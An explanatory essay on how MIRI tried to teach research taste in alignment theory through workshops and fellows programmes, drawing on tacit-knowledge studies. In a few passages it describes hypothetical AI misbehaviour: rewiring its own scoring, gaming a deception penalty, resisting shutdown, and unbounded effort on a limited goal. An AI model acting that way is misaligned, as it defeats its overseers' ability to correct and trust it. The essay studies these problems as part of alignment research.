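# How MIRI tried to teach research taste in alignment theory, and what came of it

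## MIRI's theoretical work and what research taste means in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For about the next decade, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical theory meant to make very capable AI safe before anyone had built it. MIRI closed its theory team in 2024 and now works mainly on communication and policy.

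MIRI's theoretical programme, which its researchers called agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an idealized agent should reason, decide and keep its goals. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. The team was very small, with three people in mid-2015, and had far more open problems than it could work on. Its members put great weight on good judgment about which formal problems matter, which they called research taste. MIRI spent years trying to pass it on, and some of its own people eventually said that nobody could teach it.

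Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) laid out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first research agenda. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, but most of their problems concern the more basic question of how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all.

One of these starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. The two must make the same move, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better for both. But a program that uses standard causal reasoning treats its opponent's move as fixed, because it cannot physically affect that move, and so it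 defects. To do better, it would have to work out what would happen if it made each move, even though it is deterministic and will make only one of them. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do this. The problem is harder if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Another problem concerns a ball that someone drops into a complicated machine with two exits. Ordinary probability theory can handle a reasoner who does not know which machine it is, but not one who knows the design exactly and lacks the time to work out where the ball comes out, because the theory assumes that anyone who knows the design also knows all its consequences. The shutdown problem is to find preferences under which an agent switches itself off when someone presses a button, and has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing.

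None of this looks much like engineering. A newcomer could fairly ask why MIRI picked these puzzles and left thousands of others alone.

### The unlimited-computing test

In the 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained how it chose problems. He started by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". The simplified version usually had a very simple goal and as much computing power as anyone could want. For example, suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and some robotic factories, and you wanted the universe to contain as much diamond (carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms) as possible, regardless of side effects. What program would you write?

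Suppose an indestructible box shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power can find good answers by brute force. It treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has observed and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain (in the standard version, a hypothesis *n* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>). Then it takes the action with the highest weighted average predicted score. This method is hopeless in practice, but one can write it down, and in that sense computer vision and conversation were solved problems. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is probably to pry it open and rewire the scoring.

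A program whose goal is to make diamond receives no score for it, so it has to look inside each hypothesis and count the diamond in the future that hypothesis predicts. The hypotheses are themselves programs, and nothing marks which part of a running program represents a carbon atom. If the system then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, its goal, which is defined only in terms of atoms, has to carry over to the new physics. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, however large the computer.

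The test therefore separates open problems that lack only a practical method from those that nobody knows how to solve, even in principle. MIRI worked on the second kind and left practical work on vision and language to the rest of the field, which has since made enormous progress on both.

Many problems pass the test, so Soares and Fallenstein added filters. They wanted problems concrete enough for immediate progress, neglected by other researchers, useful for aligned systems in particular, and too risky to hand over to an AI later. For example, they considered program verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) "absolutely crucial" for reliable software, but left it out primarily because a lively community already studied it.

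Their argument for working this way rests largely on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring contraption that appeared to play chess. Poe knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine and accepted that gears could carry out a calculation, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But in chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if a player's own moves did, the opponent's would not. He concluded that no mere machine could play chess, so the Turk must be a hoax. He was right about the Turk, which had a person hidden inside, but his general argument was wrong, and it took more than a century for anyone to show exactly where.

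Claude Shannon did so in 1950, with an idealized program. List every legal move, every reply to each, every answer to the reply, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then work backwards. At each position the side to move picks the continuation that is best for itself, and the result passes up the tree to the position on the board. Poe was right that no single move follows from a position. A machine can consider all of them, and the best choice does follow. The full tree is far too big to build, so Shannon's perfect player never ran. But trees and backtracking are the concepts behind practical chess programs, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone could justify confidence in a chess shortcut without them. The MIRI post carries the story on to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, and counts 46 years from Shannon's paper. (Deep Blue took its first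 game from Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won a match in 1997.)

MIRI saw the study of intelligent agents as stuck roughly where Poe was with chess. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a page at the Future of Life Institute, adds a precedent from computer security. Butler Lampson developed toy models of covert channels, hidden routes by which programs leak information, two decades before anyone observed such channels in the wild. These precedents show that the method can work, but people remember them because it did. Chess was also an easier case, because its rules define winning exactly and anyone could check at once that Shannon's program would play perfectly, whereas for an agent acting in the real world, even the statement of the problem is in doubt.

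Readers of the 2015 post pressed on this. One of them, jacob_cannell, argued that unlimited computing power might make a problem harder to think about, since good solutions in fields like computer graphics consist of approximations that owe their shape to scarce resources. Soares answered that one can always leave spare computing power unused. He also pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose builders piled up ad hoc rules until Judea Pearl and others worked out a proper theory of probabilistic models. (By jacob_cannell's recollection, that theory displaced expert systems in only a few areas.)

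Another commenter made what seems the better objection, that extra computing power may be harmless in itself but still draw attention to the wrong problem. The puzzle about atoms and protons arises if the system has one true model of the world that it must keep replacing. A system with limited resources would hold several models at once and switch between them as needed. Its designers would face a different puzzle, which ordinary machine learning might solve along the way. Soares imagined asking a future programmer how their AI builds its model of the world. One answer he considered was that the programmer would not know, having just trained a big neural net for a long time. Developers of today's language models would have to give a similar answer. Soares would see that answer as describing the danger, while to his critics it suggests that MIRI was studying the wrong thing. No experiment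 available in 2015 could have settled the disagreement, so researchers had to choose a side without one.

### Deconfusion and the three uses of taste

MIRI's theoretical work aimed to help people think clearly, and solving one of its problems would not produce software that anyone wanted to run. In MIRI's research update, Nate Soares (2018) called this aim deconfusion, by which he meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Once people can think clearly about a question, they can formalize it.

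His plainest example is infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. Soares writes that he was muddled about this when he was ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Georg Cantor cleared it up in the nineteenth century by asking whether the members of two collections can pair off with nothing left over. If they can, the collections are the same size. If we add eight new items to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new items with 1 to 8 and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so the size has not changed, and the paradox goes away because subtracting one infinite size from another has no definite answer. By twenty Soares could think about infinity without the confusion, and he did not need Cantor's talent to do it because he could learn concepts that someone else had already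 built.

Deconfusion is thus fairly easy to pass on once someone has achieved it. Research taste is needed earlier, when nobody has the concepts yet. It means judging which problems, approaches and partial results are worth pursuing, before any result can confirm that judgment. The term covers at least three abilities, and the 2014 agenda has examples of each.

Research taste shows most obviously in the choice of problem. Soares and Fallenstein admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some people as generic AI theory, and that a more intuitive list of problems might put more weight on constraining AI systems or teaching them values. They kept their list because they expected a general theory of reliable reasoning to make aligned systems much easier to design.

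Research taste also involves judging an approach. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, and propose starting with agents that reason in formal logic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle for such agents. A consistent logical system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent cannot simply argue that its successor is sound because the two reason the same way. Real agents will reason with probabilities, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that the obstacle may look like an artifact of the logical setting. They still judged it worth studying there, and could point to early signs that many of the difficulties carry over to probabilistic versions.

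Research taste also includes spotting the flaw in a proposal. For example, penalizing an agent for deceiving its operators gives it an incentive to find behaviour that misleads them but falls just outside the definition of deception in its code. The agenda treats such penalties as probably doomed for this reason.

People get feedback on these abilities at very different speeds. A flaw in a proposal can come out in an afternoon, because one person can describe an agent that satisfies the proposal but still behaves badly, and the others can check the description. An approach may take months or years to either produce theorems or stall. It may not be clear whether a problem was worth choosing until someone builds the kind of AI the theory was for. A person can also have one of these abilities without the others, such as being quick to find flaws in other people's ideas but having poor instincts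 about what to start.

Soares writes in MIRI's 2018 update that it used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste from the people it hired. He also acknowledges that outsiders had little evidence by which to judge its research. The main example in the update is logical induction, a MIRI result on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It excited Soares because a few years earlier no one could write down any such theory. He grants that machine learning researchers do not use it, and that for now people have to recognize deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. MIRI also announced in the update that it would keep most new results private, which left fewer people able to disagree.

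### Polanyi and the laser builders

If researchers cannot say how they choose, their knowledge is largely tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully state it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up in the line "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) traces the line to Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension*.

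Polanyi (1966) says in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules explain how anyone finds a good idea for starting a scientific inquiry. He compares this to everyday skills, such as recognizing a face among a million without being able to say how. A cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but knowing the formula doesn't help someone who is falling off. Polanyi thinks choosing a problem depends on the same kind of knowledge. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* reproduced in *more Meno*, he says that to see a problem is to see something hidden, a coherence among facts that nobody has yet put together, and that the problem is good if this hunch is true.

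Polanyi thought such knowledge could still be taught. Medical students struggle for weeks over X-rays of the lung and then learn to read them. According to Polanyi, the pupil discovers by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him, and afterwards cannot tell it either. People usually learn by practicing beside someone who already has the skill. *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* quotes his view that only examples of an art in practice can transmit it. Written instruction is still useful. A learner driver who memorizes the manual benefits from it once practice has turned the text into habit.

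In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this works among scientists by following British laboratories as they tried to copy a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO<sub>2</sub> laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories. The laser was neither expensive nor exotic, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

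Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped, four involved a person going to work elsewhere for a time. He also heard of two cases in which people failed after learning from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

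Part of the reason was that the successful builders did not know what mattered. In *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. A visitor would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame, but someone with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Builders also took trouble over things that did not matter. One laboratory could not machine electrodes to a precise mathematical profile, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

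Decades later, in a conversation published by Fetz and Collins, he remembered "a very clean result" in which people whose lasers worked had spent time with others whose lasers worked, and people whose lasers did not work had not. The result in the 1974 paper is messier, because attempts that followed a visit often failed too, and led to more visits and calls. Contact was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Rival laboratories also concealed information by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so some of what was missing from the journals could have been put into words.

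*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) separates such cases, including trade secrets, habits that neither party has noticed, and abilities, like speaking grammatically, that people acquire only by immersion. Its own case is closer to research judgment than the laser is. Physicists in Moscow had reported for some twenty years that vibrations in sapphire die away extremely slowly, but no Western group could match their figures until 1999. A Glasgow team then succeeded after repeated weeks of work alongside a Russian colleague. The team's leader said that they had mostly learned patience. They had been accepting a value once several runs agreed, while their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

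It is debatable how widely this argument applies. An editorial in *Nature*, *A little knowledge* (2014), returned to the sapphire dispute and called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Collins believes his point also holds for theory, but he chose experimenters because their skill shows in visible objects, and he admitted he did not know how to observe the same thing in theorists. Applying his point to agent foundations is reasoning by analogy. Some tacit knowledge also eventually becomes explicit. Once people understood the role of inductance, anyone could write it down. Soares says that Michael Faraday could similarly convey his intuitions about electromagnetism only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

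### Learning taste when feedback is slow

Unlike anyone trying to learn research taste, the laser builders had a clear test of success, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied the early detectors of gravitational waves, but he could not repeat his laser study there because the physicists disagreed about whether anyone had a working detector. He writes in *Physics Today* that scientists in that position cannot settle the matter by repeating the experiment, since they disagree about what counts as repeating it properly. Instead, he says, they argue and eventually reach broad agreement.

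Agent foundations is much more like the wave detectors. Others can check whether a proof is right, but whether the theorem was worth proving may stay an open question for decades. Meanwhile, learners get no feedback on their choice of problem, and neither do their teachers. In Collins's study, only people with a working laser could teach others to make one, and no one in alignment theory could show that they had the equivalent. Working closely with someone also builds trust. The Glasgow team believed the Russian results long before they could reproduce them, but they had seen their visitor correctly predict that a change would make a reading worse. Admiration for a theorist's judgment can grow in much the same way with far fewer such checks.

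Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute what they do, has written one of the more practical accounts of research taste. He uses "taste" broadly, for the judgment behind any open-ended research decision, including which odd result to chase and which experiment would be convincing. He thinks talent matters but taste is largely learned. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with data, except that researchers get their data slowly. They may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the idea behind a project was good, and years to learn whether they chose the right problem. He therefore expects people to improve at designing experiments long before they improve at choosing problems, and tells them not to worry about it. He also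 warns that researchers generally become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are right, and that taste from one field often carries over badly to another.

Much of his advice is about learning more from each piece of evidence. He recommends writing down a prediction before the result comes in, and going back later to ask whether a failure was due to bad luck, bad execution or bad judgment. Most of all, he recommends using a mentor, because a conversation can provide feedback that would otherwise take months. He suggests that before researchers ask a mentor which of two experiments to run, they guess the answer and the reasons for it. When the guess is wrong, they find out what the mentor saw, then repeat the reasoning back in their own words.

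In interpretability, a mentor's judgment has usually been tested by many experiments. At MIRI, a student could guess a mentor's verdict on a problem and hear the real one the same day, but neither could soon find out whether the verdict was correct. Nanda also suggests that beginners choose projects that give partial results early. The closest equivalent in agent foundations is a small theorem or counterexample, which can show that a step was sound but not whether the problem was worth the effort.

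## Workshops and summer fellows, 2013 to 2016

Until early 2013, MIRI did some research but put most of its effort into public outreach. It ran a conference called the Singularity Summit and promoted the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to reason well. Then its leaders decided they had done enough outreach and turned to technical research. But at the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees.

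MIRI planned to find more researchers by holding workshops. It had tried this in November 2012, when four researchers spent a week together and produced the core of a paper on how a system that reasons in probabilities could define truth. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, wrote that the workshops that followed were meant to show MIRI whom to hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on those problems. He did not list teaching people to choose problems for themselves as an aim.

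The technical problems were also a way to get people interested in strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker says that technical work attracts very intelligent people more easily than strategy research does. He wanted such people to think about strategy too, so he was recruiting workshop participants for a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of advanced AI.

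### The workshops of 2013

MIRI's first workshop of 2013, held in April, was deliberately broad. Twelve people came over three weeks, though only five could stay throughout, and they tried as many open problems as they could. MIRI wanted to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. One of the problems they made the most progress on was the prisoner's dilemma between computer programs. They improved on earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, which led to a paper on how programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate.

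Four one-week workshops followed, each with 8 to 13 people and a narrower subject. Every workshop that year opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems, which the participants then worked on together. At the September workshop, on decision theory, the group brainstormed questions that might be well posed, made some progress on formalizing one decision theory, and invented new toy problems. A newcomer could come close to seeing research taste in use by watching more experienced people decide which questions were worth stating precisely.

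The December workshop led to seven short technical reports. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky and Fallenstein as authors, but also newcomers such as Jeremy Hahn, from Harvard, and Nate Soares, who then worked at Google.

Thirty-five researchers attended workshops in 2013. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a faculty position and almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know more about related results and productive research tactics, but MIRI was already selective. It received 227 serious applications between June and December, and by the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising and had 47 left to process. Twenty-three of the 60 came to a workshop that year, about half of whom had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. It expected to hire two of the year's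 participants in the first half of 2014.

When MIRI asked first-time attendees how happy they were to have come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10. But Muehlhauser had hoped more of them would go on to work independently on the problems. His explanation was that people who treat the problems as interesting mathematics can "work all day on stuff that's very close to what we care about" and still produce nothing useful. The people who contributed most kept the AI problem in mind while they did the mathematics.

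If he was right, someone could have a doctorate in the relevant mathematics, attend the tutorials, and still choose the wrong problem. This could be because research taste is separate from mathematical ability, or because MIRI, which judged what was useful, had unusual opinions about it.

### What a newcomer could learn from reading

The mathematics was much easier to teach. In March 2013 MIRI published a page of recommended courses and textbooks for would-be researchers. Only about a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it that year, but it drew more visitors than MIRI's donation page, and some supporters said they routinely sent it to clever young acquaintances.

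Soares was the best example of its success. He worked through several of the textbooks and quickly learned enough mathematics to attend the December workshop, which Muehlhauser said he could not have done before. MIRI invited him for the first two days, with the option to stay longer if things went well. They did, and MIRI made him a research associate, which was then a loose and mostly unpaid role. He joined full time in April 2014 and became executive director in June 2015.

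Soares also wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which lists what to read for each part of the agenda. A guide like this can list the logic to learn before reading about Gödel's theorem and self-trusting agents, and explain why MIRI chose those topics. But a reader who finishes it will still have trouble judging a topic it doesn't cover.

CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and worked closely with MIRI. When it announced its 2016 programmes in the post *Several free CFAR summer programs on rationality*, a reader asked why it could not offer courses online. A reply compared learning habits of thought from text to learning breakdancing from a textbook, since "you can't watch it breakdance". Learners need practice with good feedback, and instructors who are still working out their explanations need to see quickly which ones fail. This is close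 to Polanyi's view of how people learn a skill. The reply acknowledged that the Sequences, which are only text, had changed some people's mental habits.

### The summer of 2015

In 2015 MIRI expanded its workshops and teaching. Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that the aim was to "loosen our talent bottleneck" and find more people who could do MIRI's kind of research.

MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops between May and August, each on a single topic from the agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty (the subject of MIRI's later result on logical induction), and one on how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. The participants discussed open problems and began projects together. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists everyone who came. Four people from MIRI (Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, who had joined in March)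 attended all six, with five to seven visitors each time. Few university courses have such a low ratio of students to teachers.

The May workshop gives an example of what people could learn about each other in that time. Scott Garrabrant, a visitor from UCLA, proposed a conjecture there about how a deterministic program could use the lengths of certain proofs to work out what would happen if it acted differently. He and others later revised the conjecture, and Sam Eisenstat, another visitor, showed that both versions were false. Malo Bourgon (2016), who became MIRI's chief operating officer, describes this in the organisation's review of 2015. MIRI eventually gave up on the approach, but it hired Garrabrant in December. Even a false conjecture can be good evidence of someone's taste, because it shows what that person thinks is worth asking. This one was also precise enough for someone else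 to refute.

The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program ran from July 7 to 26, between the fourth and fifth workshops. It was a last-minute idea, and CFAR made it conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. The programme had no formal prerequisites, though the organisers looked for both mathematical aptitude and knowledge. They expected people with very different backgrounds to teach each other. Attendance was free, and MIRI covered the costs and paid CFAR $85,000 to develop and teach the curriculum.

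The stated intent was to boost participants "as far as possible in four skills", a phrase that also appears in the 2018 announcement for a successor programme, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. The announcement lists CFAR's general reasoning techniques first, then the ability to think clearly about the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky problems. Someone might need these habits of thought before doing any research.

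CFAR had to write a lot of new material for the programme. In its review of the year, CFAR reports that having researchers as students helped, because they "stubbornly insisted" on building models of what the instructors were trying to convey. This is a good way to make tacit knowledge explicit, since a teacher who has only ever demonstrated a skill can learn a lot about it from a student who keeps asking how it works. Even so, the staff felt afterwards that they had missed many opportunities, and they planned to do better the following summer.

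### Two events in 2016

The second fellows programme began in June 2016 and lasted 16 days. Its 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) divides the programme into four phases.

It started with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. Participants then spent three days working together on research topics, much as they would have at a MIRI workshop, and had another day off. In the last three days, they met MIRI researchers one to one, planned future research and collaborations, and discussed security mindset, the habit of looking at a system the way an attacker would. They also practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people attach probabilities to their predictions and later check how well they did.

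The retreat was the longest phase, and only three days went to research. This makes sense if general habits of thought carry over to choosing research problems. CFAR believed they do, but the programme was not designed to test that belief. Forecasting was one of the few activities with a clear score. It gives people practice in noticing when they are overconfident, but only on questions that resolve quickly, and whether someone chose a good problem in agent foundations does not become clear quickly.

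Just before this, MIRI had hosted a very different event with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford: a 22-day colloquium for scientists from universities and industry on making AI robust and beneficial. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) describes a plan for talks from Wednesday to Friday, workshops at the weekend, and open days when people could drop by for discussion. People could apply to attend any part.

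Over 50 people from 25 institutions came to the colloquium, but only about 15 attended on a typical day of talks or workshops. It included 17 talks, one of them by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and four weekend workshops. As MIRI had wanted, researchers who had never met, or had only talked remotely, started new conversations and some new collaborations. But attendees told MIRI that the event would have been better with more structure. MIRI concluded that it should compress the schedule next time and run more focused events like its earlier workshops.

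The two events had about the same number of people in the room on a given day. The fellows programme had the same 14 people for two weeks, so someone at MIRI could see how a person's ideas changed from the first day of research to the last. Visitors to the colloquium presented work they had already chosen to do. Talks are good for learning about results, but they usually leave out the ideas the speaker tried and dropped, which someone learning taste would most want to know. MIRI went back to short workshops that autumn, each lasting three days with 8 to 13 people.

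### A list of skills

In its review of 2015, CFAR links to a "working document" of skills that the first fellows programme tried to teach, and calls it "highly incoherent". This is probably *How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations for beneficial superintelligence*, an undated 15-page outline with no named author. Some of the notes come from "Anna" and "Eliezer", presumably Anna Salamon of CFAR and Yudkowsky.

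The outline has seven main headings, ranging from the drive to win to effective collaboration, which has one entry followed only by "lots of other things". Most entries have a short justification in the form "As an AI alignment researcher, I need…". Much of the outline concerns courage and emotional stability. A researcher should feel allowed to work on the whole problem without credentials and be able to keep caring about it for decades without burning out.

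The outline lists taste under "research relevance-detection", the ability to tell what is central to a problem. It describes good taste as a sensitivity to simplicity, beauty and elegance, and to which arguments and models are likely to be productive. It notes that this is roughly what the programmer and essayist Paul Graham means by the word. The only other entry under the heading is a bracketed note, "domain-experience? what else?". Although the outline is about how to make a researcher, it defines taste and gives a reason to want it but includes no exercise for acquiring it.

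The outline has much more on research strategy, which includes knowing all the pieces of the problem and when to tackle each one. It recommends drawing a diagram of the boxes inside an AI and what each one does. The diagram will look awful and be wrong, but it gives the researcher an overall picture to correct. The outline also advises researchers to keep asking what would follow if they solved their current problem. The answer can still be a long way from safe AI, but they should worry if their story of how it helps includes a step where "a miracle occurs".

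Another check is to ask whether a box marked with question marks contains the whole problem. The outline's example is a design for a chess player with a box for memory, some other boxes, and a "good move detector". Someone with that diagram has made no more progress than Poe, because finding good moves was the part he thought no machine could do.

The outline also recommends a library of concrete scenarios for how things might play out with advanced AI. Researchers can check new ideas against these scenarios long before they have a theory to use instead, much as mathematicians try a conjecture on a few familiar cases before attempting a proof.

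The most detailed part of the outline starts from these examples and sets out a procedure for finding where an idea fails, called "PressurePointing". The outline describes this skill as overwhelmingly important because almost no proposal solves the whole problem, yet people keep announcing that theirs does. When nearly every proposal fails, saying that one fails is not much of an achievement, and it is more useful to find out where it fails.

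One proposal for making an AI safe is to give it a small goal, such as making one tonne of diamond rather than as much as possible, in the hope that it will do a modest job and stop.

A researcher who can't think of an objection to an idea should test it on a standard example, and the outline suggests a machine that makes diamond. Once the machine has made its tonne, it still can't be quite certain that it has succeeded, because its scales might be wrong. It can become slightly more certain by building more and better scales, and it has nothing else to do. The researcher should then state this failure in general terms. Here, limiting the goal does not limit the effort, as long as more effort makes success a little more likely.

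(Someone who is still stuck can imagine hearing, as a solid fact, that the idea had failed, and ask what the reason would turn out to be. It can also help to ask what a person who disbelieved the idea would say, in a form that person would accept.)

The next step is to ask whether the criticism is true and to argue the other side. A defender of the small goal might suggest the obvious repair, which is to have the machine stop once it is 99% sure. Any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing the tonne would then be good enough, and the machine would have no reason to keep building scales.

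The next step is to check whether the repaired idea still keeps the machine's effects small, as the original was meant to. The new rule allows a modest plan, but it equally allows covering a continent with diamond factories. The last step is to ask whether the first criticism was the most important one or only a technicality. In this case it was fairly easy to fix, and the deeper flaw is that limiting a machine's goal does not limit how it pursues that goal. MIRI was interested in this problem at the time. Bourgon lists a paper by Jessica Taylor, who joined in August 2015, on a safer alternative to machines that maximize.

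Someone could learn these steps in an afternoon, and they would probably help, but they require judgment at the start and the end. The procedure begins with the hope that "maybe your brain just generates something", and an experienced researcher will think of much better objections than a beginner. It is also unclear when to stop. The outline warns against becoming so good at criticism that everything seems false, becoming so good at repairs that everything seems true, or going back and forth forever. At some point a person is supposed to stare at the idea and realize that it is simply right. Two people who follow the same steps may reach that point at different times, and the outline has no rule for deciding who is correct.

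### Finding talent and creating it

MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 fellows programme. It described the programmes as useful for identifying people to hire, but said they focused primarily on developing problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions. In a statement that CFAR quotes, Soares called the 2015 programme "a resounding success" and said many participants had gained new skills relevant to alignment research.

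One participant disagreed in the comments on CFAR's review, saying it was not at all clear that anyone had gained new skills. In this person's view, people had learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, become convinced of various positions and made friends, which was more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he was not claiming to have developed skill in the median participant. He said that turning half the attendees into researchers was in "I'll-eat-my-hat territory", and that he would count it as a resounding success if three weeks caused at least one very talented person to become an alignment researcher who otherwise would not have.

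That is a reasonable standard for an employer, but a programme could meet it without teaching anyone anything. Suppose a brilliant mathematician arrives with excellent judgment, hears a convincing case that AI is dangerous, and changes jobs. The programme has changed this person's field without improving their judgment. Now suppose another participant arrives with ordinary judgment and gets much better by working with Yudkowsky. In both cases MIRI would report a new hire who had attended its programme and gone on to do good research.

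Garrabrant's case shows how hard it is to tell whether the fellows programme improved a researcher's judgment or gave MIRI the time it needed to see how good that judgment already was. He was probably the full-time hire, since he was the last of the four researchers who joined in 2015 and Bourgon credits the summer's events with the job offer. But he had already proposed his conjecture at the workshop in May, two months before the programme began, and he worked for MIRI as a research associate before he joined full time.

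Following equally promising applicants who did not attend could reveal more. The 2015 programme might have produced such a group by accident, because CFAR announced it so late that some people already had summer plans. Neither CFAR's review nor MIRI's recap includes such a comparison.

Testing people before and after would be another way. In 2015 CFAR devised a provisional measure of how "strategically useful" participants were before and after its training, but found it too unwieldy, and too awkward to use on people regularly. For research taste, the best available test would have been whether participants came to agree more with MIRI's researchers, but they could have done that just by learning what MIRI liked.

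The evidence from these years suggests that the programmes found talent more than they created it. MIRI and CFAR selected people carefully before they arrived, the programmes were short, and the strongest claim Soares would defend was about a few exceptional people. Soares himself is the clearest case of learning, but what he is known to have learned before his first workshop was mathematics, from textbooks.

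Whether a programme found researchers or taught them hardly mattered for MIRI's own hiring, because MIRI gained a researcher either way. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants many more such researchers. A programme that only finds people stops growing when it runs out of suitable ones, but one that teaches could also train people MIRI would have turned away.

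## Pair research and open-ended exploration, as written down in 2019

A MIRI workshop had room for about a dozen people. MIRI hoped to reach many more through MIRIx, a programme of local groups that met to work on its research problems. The idea came from Scott Garrabrant and a few others outside MIRI, who wanted to hold events like its workshops on their own. They first called them something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI thought the name implied that it was running the events, so it suggested MIRIx, after TEDx, the independent local versions of the TED talks.

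MIRI (2014) launched the programme in May 2014, offering money to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who wanted to hold a workshop. A workshop could be several days of work on one problem, or a few friends reading MIRI papers, scribbling on a whiteboard and going out to dinner. A MIRI researcher sometimes visited or called in to the first meeting to give tutorials. MIRI's web page for the programme lists groups in 15 places, from Los Angeles and Oxford to Kagoshima in Japan. On that page MIRI says it paid for the workshops to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find people to invite to its own workshops, and to find people to hire. It does not list teaching people to choose problems as a reason, and it did not for the workshops of 2013 either.

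By 2019 MIRI was also telling the groups how to do research. That March, MIRI (2019) announced its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, based on what MIRI had seen make research groups succeed or fail. The guide is the fullest public account of how MIRI's staff worked. The whole research team signed it, and team member Abram Demski posted it online.

The team explained the purpose of MIRIx by comparing the alignment problem to a solid iron cube, one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so roughly 150 people could move it if each lifted 100 pounds, but only about ten can get their hands on it. MIRI did not want its own staff to be the only people working on the problem, or to become the authority on what kinds of thinking others should do. This was a change of tone for an organisation that until recently had hired only people whose taste closely matched its own.

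### Starting from one's own questions

People often asked MIRI how anyone could do real research in an afternoon when even a summer internship felt too short. The team answered that someone who can't make progress in five minutes won't make any in a million years. It attributed the question to a common view of research, in which people first study what others have worked out and then add something new.

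MIRI had several objections to "study, then contribute". People who think this way try to absorb as much information as possible, when they should be looking for the information they need to understand something. There is always more to read, and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough, so an anxious student can put off original work forever. Someone who just reads papers also implicitly assumes that other people know what he needs to learn. For the sake of the field as a whole, MIRI also did not want a hundred bright people asking the same questions from the same assumptions, so it told newcomers to stop asking what the open questions were and ask, "What are *my* questions in this field?"

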